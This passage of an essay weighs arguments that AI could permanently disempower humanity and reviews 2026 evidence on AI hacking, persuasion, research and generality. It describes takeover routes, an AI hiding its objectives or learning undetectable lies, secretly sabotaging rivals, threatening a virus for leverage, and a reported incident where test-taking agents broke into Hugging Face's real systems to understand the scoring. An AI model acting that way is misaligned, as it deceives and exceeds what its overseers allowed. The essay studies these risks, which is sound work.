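Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40%, partly because an unsafe system has to look attractive before anyone will use it. Ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and companies have reasons to avoid lawsuits and public anger. A system could hide its objectives until after its release, but only if it cared about being released and nobody caught it. If premise 3 is true, people are building unsafe systems that are tempting to use, and Carlsmith thinks some of the less responsible developers would probably use them.

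There is a large gap between the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 and the permanent disempowerment in premise 5. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion, and humans were still in charge afterwards. But unlike a hurricane, AI systems that seek power could try to cause more damage. If they had already caused a trillion dollars of it, Carlsmith thinks humanity would be in serious trouble, though it might still recover.

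These probabilities are rough. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Dividing an argument into many steps can also make its conclusion seem too unlikely, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have a 35% chance of all being true. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and the overall probability was again about 5%. The similar result is weak confirmation, since he was used to the longer version and tried to make the two consistent.

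The total also leaves out some ways AI could take power. For example, a system that wasn't an APS system might still seek power, or someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### What a higher threshold would change

Suppose we replace APS systems with superintelligences throughout the argument. The higher threshold makes premise 1 less likely and premise 5 more likely. If we lower premise 1 to 40%, raise premise 5 to 60% and leave the rest alone, the total is:

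0.40 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 4.7%

The new figures are invented, and the probabilities of the other premises might change too. A superintelligence might hide its objectives better during tests, making premise 3 more likely, but governments might also be more careful with it, making premise 4 less likely.

The 4.7% is close to the original 5.1%, but it leaves out takeovers by systems weaker than superintelligence. The 5.1% includes those as well as takeovers by superintelligences, because a superintelligence that plans and understands power is also an APS system.

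The figures also imply how dangerous the weaker systems are. There is a 25% chance (65% − 40%) that APS systems will be possible by 2070 but superintelligence won't. Suppose premises 2 to 4 are equally likely either way, and ignore cases where both kinds are possible but the weaker kind takes over first. Then premise 5 can have an overall probability of 40% only if it has a probability of about 8% when superintelligence isn't possible:

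(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.65 = 0.40

Someone who thinks 8% is too low has to raise the overall estimate. If weaker systems had a 30% chance of disempowering humanity at this step, premise 5 would rise to about 48%, and the risk of catastrophe to about 6.2%. To judge which figure is right, we have to consider how weaker AI might take power, because we can't infer the answer from the choice of threshold.

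### An AI with only the abilities it needs

People worry about superintelligence because it would presumably have whatever abilities a takeover requires. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) argues that an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous. He calls them "crucial capabilities" and focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, though he expects there are others. In the book chapter that this piece summarises, Sotala says these capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. Yampolskiy also thinks that AI could be dangerous if it surpassed humans in just a few strategic domains.

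To disempower humanity, an AI only has to be ahead of us in the abilities that matter for gaining power. This is a good reply to people who dismiss the risk because intelligence isn't a single scale.

The ability an AI would need to disempower humanity depends on the defences against it and on what people have already put it in charge of. Sotala points out that anyone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence. An AI with that authority could do the same without outperforming humans at anything, though starting a war is much easier than ruling the world afterwards.

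An AI might also gain control without escaping from its developers. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google grows steadily more powerful by following the advice of an AI strategist. The AI is officially only an adviser, but Google's actions become more and more questionable, and by then society can't stop the company. The AI also writes code that secretly sabotages other AI projects, and Google becomes the dominant power in the world. This AI would have to be excellent at strategy and programming, but it could be useless at medicine, teaching or music.

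Any scenario this detailed is unlikely. Google's engineers might find the hidden code, or its directors might ignore the advice. But Sotala's main point is that there are many routes to catastrophe, and AI would need only one. If five independent routes each had a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Real routes aren't independent, since better computer security might block several at once, so the true chance would probably be closer to that of the most likely route alone.

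### Dung's argument

Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, draws a much stronger conclusion than Carlsmith, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument is roughly:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If people are able to build such AI, someone will.
3. If someone builds such AI, someone will build a version with goals that its designers didn't intend.
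4. If someone builds that version, it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed.

The last step is true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. The first premise therefore has to include much of what Carlsmith puts in his fifth. Dung invites readers to choose their own probabilities for the premises. Even if each of the first four had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before, the probability that all four are true, and that the conclusion therefore follows, would be only about 41%.

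Dung thinks many kinds of powerful AI, in Carlsmith's sense, could disempower humanity. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever had enough to train one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. The copies wouldn't get tired and could communicate almost instantly. People might also connect them to the internet or military equipment, and the copies might help design better AI.

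Copies and access are good reasons to think that AI could disempower humanity without being superintelligent. The ability to design better AI is a weaker reason, because an AI that had to improve itself a great deal before taking power might be superintelligent by then.

Dung also argues that humans dominate other mammals because of our superior mental abilities. Like the comparison with chimpanzees, this supports the claim that AI with broad strategic skills could disempower us, but it doesn't show how broad those skills would have to be. A million copies of an AI that was better than us only at hacking still couldn't run factories or negotiate with governments.

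### Many systems and smaller catastrophes

Different AI systems working together could each supply skills the others lacked. Carlsmith says that even systems with fairly different objectives might cooperate against humans, since each might expect to do better if humans had less power. But the systems might compete too, and people could try to exploit their rivalries.

Joe Carlsmith thinks humans would be in a weak position if nearly all the most capable APS systems (those with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness) sought power in unintended ways and also controlled most scientific and economic progress. In his view, serious risk doesn't require a sudden leap in ability.

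Competition could lead AI systems to act before they are likely to succeed. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over if it tries today and a 30% chance if it prepares for another year without a rival taking over first. If there is a 90% chance that a rival will take over during that year, waiting reduces the AI's chance to 3% (0.1 × 0.3). If its only goal is to maximize its chance of taking over, it will try today, even though it will probably fail.

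Sotala describes a world in which many AI systems reason this way. Few or none succeed, but some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. He says such an AI has a "major strategic advantage", meaning it could seriously damage human well-being around the world and cause at least ten million deaths. A decisive strategic advantage would let it dominate the world.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* warns against treating evidence that AI could cause severe harm as evidence that it could permanently disempower humanity. A disaster that killed ten million people would be terrible, but it would kill about one person in 800, and the survivors could still decide their own future. Anyone who argues that AI could cause permanent disempowerment also has to explain why people couldn't recover.

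The damage from one AI failure could make the next one worse. Governments dealing with a disaster would find it harder to cooperate or plan ahead, so Sotala thinks another out-of-control AI might do more harm than it could have before. Carlsmith adds that an AI might behave well for years only because people would catch it if it didn't. If other systems disrupted society enough, it might decide that seeking power was now worth the risk.

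### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could also disempower humans without any attack. People could hand over one crucial part of society after another to AI until they had very little control over the resources they needed to survive, as jesswhittles explains in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*.

Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did nearly all the work and guarded government buildings, and taxes on automated companies funded the government, people would lose much of this leverage even if no law changed.

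AI might not have to be better than humans at anything to disempower them. Suppose an accountant costs a company $60,000 a year, and an AI does the job slightly worse for $600. Many companies would choose the AI, and their rivals would have to follow or charge higher prices. The AI wouldn't need to seek power, because people would give it more responsibility to save money. Such an AI might not meet Carlsmith's threshold, and it wouldn't satisfy his fourth premise. If it could still lead to permanent disempowerment, then AI doesn't have to meet his threshold to disempower humanity, and this risk has to be added to his estimate.

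However, an economy could do without people only if AI could handle farming, nursing, repairs, accounting and government. This could be one system or thousands of specialised ones. In Sotala's version, the process begins with narrow AI, and later upgrades make some of the systems generally intelligent. The gradual route therefore requires less skill at any one task than a violent takeover, but probably a wider range of skills.

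People could also stop working without losing power. Pensioners don't work, but they vote, own property and influence governments. A country whose citizens owned the automated companies and could replace the AI that ran them might be rich and free. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes AI systems gaining power from humans losing it, and asks what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. If AI doubled the size of the economy and controlled the new half, it would gain a great deal of power while people kept their wealth. But it could then outbid them for land or political influence, so they might still lose power.

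*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* says that delegating work to AI doesn't disempower people as long as they can still replace the AI or change the arrangement. They would be permanently disempowered only if they had no realistic way to regain influence. A city that stopped using an AI to run its buses could hire drivers again within months. But a country that had used AI to run its power stations for 50 years might have nobody left who knew how the stations worked, and switching the AI off could cause blackouts that voters wouldn't accept.

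Each company or government might make a sensible decision without anybody choosing the overall result. This differs from the deliberate sharing of power that Carlsmith thinks might be right, because people wouldn't have known what they were agreeing to. It would also be hard to say when to stop, since no single decision would disempower anyone.

### Savants and the lifetime of civilisation

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) argues that superintelligence would add little to the danger we already face. He worries more about "savants", software that is much better than humans in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts protein structures. People with bad intentions could use savants to design dangerous microbes, even if the AI had no objectives of its own.

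Sotos distinguishes an intelligence from the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and words. Joseph Stalin was able to have a million people killed because he controlled the Soviet security services, and he couldn't have done it with the same brain if he had lived in Switzerland. Sotos concludes that we should worry less about how intelligent an AI is and more about what people and machines can use to cause harm.

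He supports this with a formula. Suppose N people could each end civilisation, and each has the same probability, P, of doing so in any year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(N × y). The median lifetime is the number of years after which this chance has fallen to one half:

median lifetime = ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P))

When P is small, the median lifetime is very close to 0.693 divided by the sum of everyone's yearly risk. If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation in a given year, the total yearly risk is 0.003, and the median lifetime is 0.693 ÷ 0.003, or 231 years. A superintelligence with the same one-in-a-million chance would add as much risk as one more biologist, shortening the median by only 28 days.

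But this result depends on assuming that the superintelligence is no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which would make it as dangerous as 50,000 of his biologists. The total yearly risk would then rise from 0.003 to 0.053, and by his formula the median lifetime would fall from 231 years to about 13.

The table shows what happens if more people can end civilisation.

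| People able to end civilisation | Median lifetime without superintelligence | Median lost to a superintelligence as dangerous as one person | Median lifetime with a superintelligence that has a 5% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 7 hours | 9 years |
| 180,000 | 4 years | 11 minutes | 3 years |

Even the dangerous superintelligence makes little difference in the last row, because civilisation was already likely to end soon. Sotos calls this a ceiling effect. If humans had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. But in his example of 3,000 biologists, the dangerous superintelligence would raise the chance of civilisation ending within 20 years from about 6%, with humans alone, to about 66%.

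The figure of 180,000 is Sotos's rough count of people with sophisticated knowledge of genetic techniques, based on everyone who wrote at least five scientific articles on the subject between 2008 and 2015. Most of them probably couldn't end civilisation, and Sotos accepts that they might also need a great deal of money. Civilisation's survival since he published his estimate in 2021 isn't enough to refute it, because the formula gives civilisation about a 40% chance of surviving that long.

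He chose the 5% yearly figure to be generous to people who worry about superintelligence. In a 2008 survey, experts gave a 5% chance that superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. If we spread that over 92 years and treat a billion deaths as the end of civilisation, the median lifetime in the first row falls from 231 years to about 195. But the survey figure includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence by 2100, so the risk once it existed would be higher.

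Sotos replies that 50,000 people with the ability to end civilisation are more likely, and will arrive sooner, than software with the goal of killing everyone. He may be right, which would be a good reason to make biological weapons harder to build. But even if that danger comes first, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would add little danger if someone built one. His own figures show how much one unusually dangerous actor can matter. If 2,755 very rich people and families each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending civilisation, civilisation's median lifetime is 251 years. If one of them has a 15% yearly chance instead, it falls to 4.2 years.

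The formula also concerns the destruction of civilisation rather than an AI takeover. Sotos counts a profound loss of technology as the end of civilisation, but survivors might rebuild and still control their own future. Only extinction or a collapse with no recovery would disempower humanity permanently. In most of his examples, a person uses the software deliberately, so no AI has gained power. An AI that destroyed civilisation might also lose the electricity and spare parts it needed.

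According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it or threatening to. But a threat can bring power even if nobody carries it out. An AI that could release a deadly virus might demand computers or legal rights in return for not doing so. It would need some negotiating skill and a way to stop people from removing the threat during the talks.

### Noticing, containing and correcting weaker AI

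A weaker AI is more likely to make mistakes that reveal what it is doing. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. People would also learn from each failure. Companies could recall products, governments could pass laws, and a frightening enough failure might lead to an international ban on some kinds of AI. People have limited dangerous or disturbing technologies before. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have largely avoided cloning humans.

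People could also use AI to defend themselves. A bank could use one AI to find flaws in its software before another AI exploited them. A system that was superhuman at hacking but poor at strategy might break into a power station without knowing how to use that access to gain lasting control. Any AI, however intelligent, may need physical things that take time to make. Sotos points out that if an AI's plan required billions of doses of a virus, people would have a chance to stop the AI while it made them.

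These are good reasons to think weaker AI would usually fail. Carlsmith accepts most of them, which is partly why he gives premise 5 less than an even chance. But he doubts early failures would be enough to keep us safe.

Developers may notice a problem and still fail to solve it. If they punish an AI whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to tell only lies they can't detect. The number of known failures would then fall, and people might think they had fixed the problem. They might even conclude that the early systems misbehaved because they were stupid, when the later ones had the same objectives and were better at hiding them.

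People may also understand a danger but fail to deal with it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the climate is still warming. Carlsmith thinks AI could be similar, because careless developers would gain an advantage and put pressure on careful ones to take the same risks. But an AI disaster might be easier to trace to a particular company than a heatwave is, so it could be easier to hold someone responsible.

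The usefulness of defensive AI would depend on whether it was as good as the AI it had to stop. If safety measures made the defensive AI slower or more expensive, the attacker would have an advantage. In biology, Sotos expects defence to lag behind even with help from software. Defenders have to prepare for many weaknesses, any of which an attacker could choose, and a vaccine has to be safe as well as effective. Defensive AI could also share the attacking AI's faults. If banks, hospitals and armies all relied on the same model, one failure could affect them all at once.

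A weaker AI might be hard to switch off if it had copied itself onto computers around the world. People might have to shut down the internet to remove every copy, and they might decide that doing so would cause too much harm. Carlsmith considers whether humans could then share power with the AI, perhaps by letting it control some limited area. He doubts this would be stable, because an AI with long-term objectives would still have reasons to gain more power.

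A weaker AI would also find it hard to keep power permanently. If humans had a 10% chance of regaining control in each decade after a takeover, the chance that they would still be without it after a century would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰), and after three centuries about 4%. To make disempowerment permanent, the AI would have to keep lowering humans' chance of recovery, for example by controlling all weapons and communications, or by using its new resources to build a superintelligence. In the latter case, the weaker AI would have taken power from humanity, and the superintelligence would only have made the loss permanent.

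## Where the AI systems of 2026 stand

A test can show that an AI is powerful in Carlsmith's sense only if it measures a skill that brings power and compares the AI with the best humans. Few tests do both. Most show only whether an AI can finish a task, or how much better it is than earlier models.

### Hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack simulated company networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10.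 The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks were easy targets because nobody defended them, the model started with access, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The comparison with humans is also indirect, because an AI that finishes a 20-hour task can do an expert's work but may still be worse than the best expert.

AISI then spent five months on a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved it in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

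GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at the cyber range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attacks. The models received only a goal, and they reached it by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

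Zero Energy had automatic protection but no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it observed, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

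OpenAI said in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI also tried it on 20 newer ones. During that test, it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found new ways to attack a well-protected web browser and operating system.

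All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and the published comparisons are with GPT-5.6 Sol rather than elite human hackers. Astra may well be better than the best human hackers, especially if speed and price count, but neither OpenAI's tests nor AISI's headline results show this directly.

### Persuasion

Researchers have compared AI with top humans much more carefully in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

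The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

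AI seems to have won mainly by writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Without the limit, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

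An AI that wins through speed still qualifies under Carlsmith's definition, and outside an experiment nobody would have to slow it down. But that advantage might disappear in a face-to-face negotiation. Hackenburg and colleagues also accept that politicians, negotiators and experienced salespeople might do better than the people they tested.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

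The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months later. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This fading matters less if the AI needs someone's agreement only once, for example to get a password or a vote the next day. An AI that needed a government's support for years would probably have to keep persuading it.

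### Research and engineering

In mathematics, we can test whether AI makes discoveries that no human has made. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. A model gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the reasoning.

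GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in additional attempts with larger budgets. It solved one of the five in all six attempts, but all 172 attempts at problems outside those five failed. Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on computing across all the attempts.

Astra solved five problems that no mathematician had solved, but this doesn't show that it is a better mathematician than the best humans. The test includes only problems that humans hadn't solved, so humans were bound to score zero. If it instead included only problems that Bloom had solved and Astra hadn't, Bloom would score 100%.

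The test may also understate AI's ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem was 18 pages long in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines long in Lean.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. It is hard to tell from such releases how often AI succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about earlier results that "successes are announced and failures are not". Still, some leading mathematicians are impressed. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, said in Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically" how people do mathematical research.

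A computer can check a proof more easily than it can judge the quality of a scientific study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. The agents had six days and $3,000 of credit for each paper, and the researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agents' work.

The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When other AI programs criticised their work, the agents added caveats instead of trying a different approach. They also left more than half their credit unspent.

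Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies, but they didn't test Astra, so the result may already be out of date. But it is strong evidence that the models they did test don't outperform the best researchers, since these papers fell well short of what a good conference accepts.

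AI does better on parts of research where a program can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as improving the training of a small language model. These tests are evidence about software engineering, and they don't show that AI could design a better jet engine than the best engineers.

### Strategy

None of these tests measures political, business or military strategy, although an AI would probably need skill in at least one of these areas to take power. The hacking simulations had no human opponents who could change their plans. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers chose who the AI talked to and what about, which a political strategist would have to work out first.

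Strategy is hard to test because success takes a long time and depends partly on luck. An AI's election plan might work only because of a scandal, and nobody can rerun the election to find out. Researchers can rerun a war game, but winning one shows strategic skill only if the game is close enough to a real war.

The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues are only weak evidence about AI's skill at strategy. An agent that misjudges its time and money over six days and sticks with a failing approach would probably struggle to run a year-long campaign. But many people who are bad at science are good at politics, so we shouldn't assume that AI is bad at strategy just because these tests don't show that it is good.

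### Two scores for generality

A test of generality has to include tasks that a system hasn't practised. ARC-AGI-3, the latest ARC-AGI test, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what their actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and says humans can solve all of them.

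ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, from different "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

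The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9% on that harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

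The right score depends on what we count as the system. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. But the 99.9% score better reflects what Astra can do when people use it, because it includes the software around the model, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

On 96% of levels, Astra with the second harness also used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. This is impressive by Chollet's standard, which values learning from little practice. However, the action count includes only practice within each game, not Astra's enormous amount of earlier training. The comparison is also with ordinary people, not expert puzzle-solvers.

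ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and when it launched the test, it said a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. Unlike most jobs, the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uneven AI's abilities can be. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Yet the model scored 7.8% on games that members of the public can finish, and failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Some of this unevenness came from the software around the model, since OpenAI tripled Sol's score by changing two settings. A low score may therefore mean that a model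 lacks an ability, or only that the test prevents the model from using it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

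The intrusion shows that AI systems far short of superintelligence can attack a real company without their developer's permission, and that hundreds of agents can work together to do it. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, was not involved.

The attack also shows that a developer can be slow to notice what its own agents are doing. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

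However, the intrusion doesn't show that these agents could have disempowered humanity, or that they would have tried. Understanding a test's scoring is a narrow goal that doesn't require controlling anything after the test. People discovered the attack within days, and OpenAI then acted to contain the agents. The intrusion also did far less damage than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, let alone the permanent loss of power in his fifth. At most, it is a small example of the behaviour he worries about, in which an AI gains access its designers didn't intend because that helps it reach a goal.

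OpenAI later simulated the same kind of test, with its usual safeguards off, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. This is further evidence that ability and inclination are separate, but Astra might behave differently in situations the tests don't cover.

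### Thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies' safety policies tend to set a separate threshold for each danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one for cybersecurity, and the company first treated a model as "High" on it in February 2026. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", and it confirmed that rating in September. The "Critical" rating required stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

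This threshold is closer to Carlsmith's approach than to Bostrom's, because a single dangerous skill is enough to meet it. Astra would have met it even if it had been useless at chemistry, teaching and law. A policy that used Bostrom's definition would have required no precautions, since that definition covers only systems that far exceed humans in virtually every domain, and Astra does not.

Carlsmith compares an AI with the best humans, while OpenAI's threshold depends on the attacks a model can carry out, so a model could be "Critical" even if the best hackers were still better. OpenAI's threshold also covers attacks by people who use the model, which Carlsmith sets aside, so it would be useful even if no AI ever sought power.

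A policy that considers each danger separately may miss dangerous combinations of abilities. An AI slightly below the threshold for hacking but good at persuasion might talk an employee into revealing a password, and so not need to exploit a software flaw.

### Which thresholds AI has met

| Threshold | Reading | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Better than the best humans at one task that brings some power | Met, if text persuasion counts |
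| Powerful AI | Better than the best humans at hacking as a whole | Disputed |
| Powerful AI | Better than the best humans at scientific research as a whole | Unmet on the available evidence |
| AGI | As good as a typical skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Disputed |
| AGI | Better than the best workers in nearly every domain | Unmet |
| Superintelligence | Far beyond humans in virtually every domain | Unmet |
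| Superintelligence | Matches humans across a broad range of tasks, as in the Sanders and Casar bill | Disputed |

The best argument that powerful AI already exists combines the evidence on persuasion and hacking. AI has beaten some of the best humans at persuasion, but someone could reasonably deny that changing strangers' opinions by a few points is significant power. The power is much clearer in hacking. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. But the evidence doesn't include a direct contest with the best human hackers. AI has probably met Carlsmith's capability threshold in at least one of these two domains, though this doesn't mean it plans in pursuit of its own objectives or understands what power would bring.

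Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 supports the view that AI has reached typical-human AGI, because the model learned unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as ordinary people. But games are only one kind of task, and people who think AGI requires reliability or lasting memory can still reject that view. The higher standard, beating the best workers at nearly everything, is much further away. Even if Astra could write the papers that earlier models couldn't, it would still have to outperform the best lawyers, teachers and managers.

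No system is close to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. In persuasion, where AI has been compared most carefully with top humans, its lead over elite debaters was less than five points on a 100-point scale, and limiting the speed and length of its responses removed that lead. But GPT-6 Astra might already be a superintelligence by the much lower standard of the Sanders and Casar bill, depending on how broad a range of tasks the bill requires.
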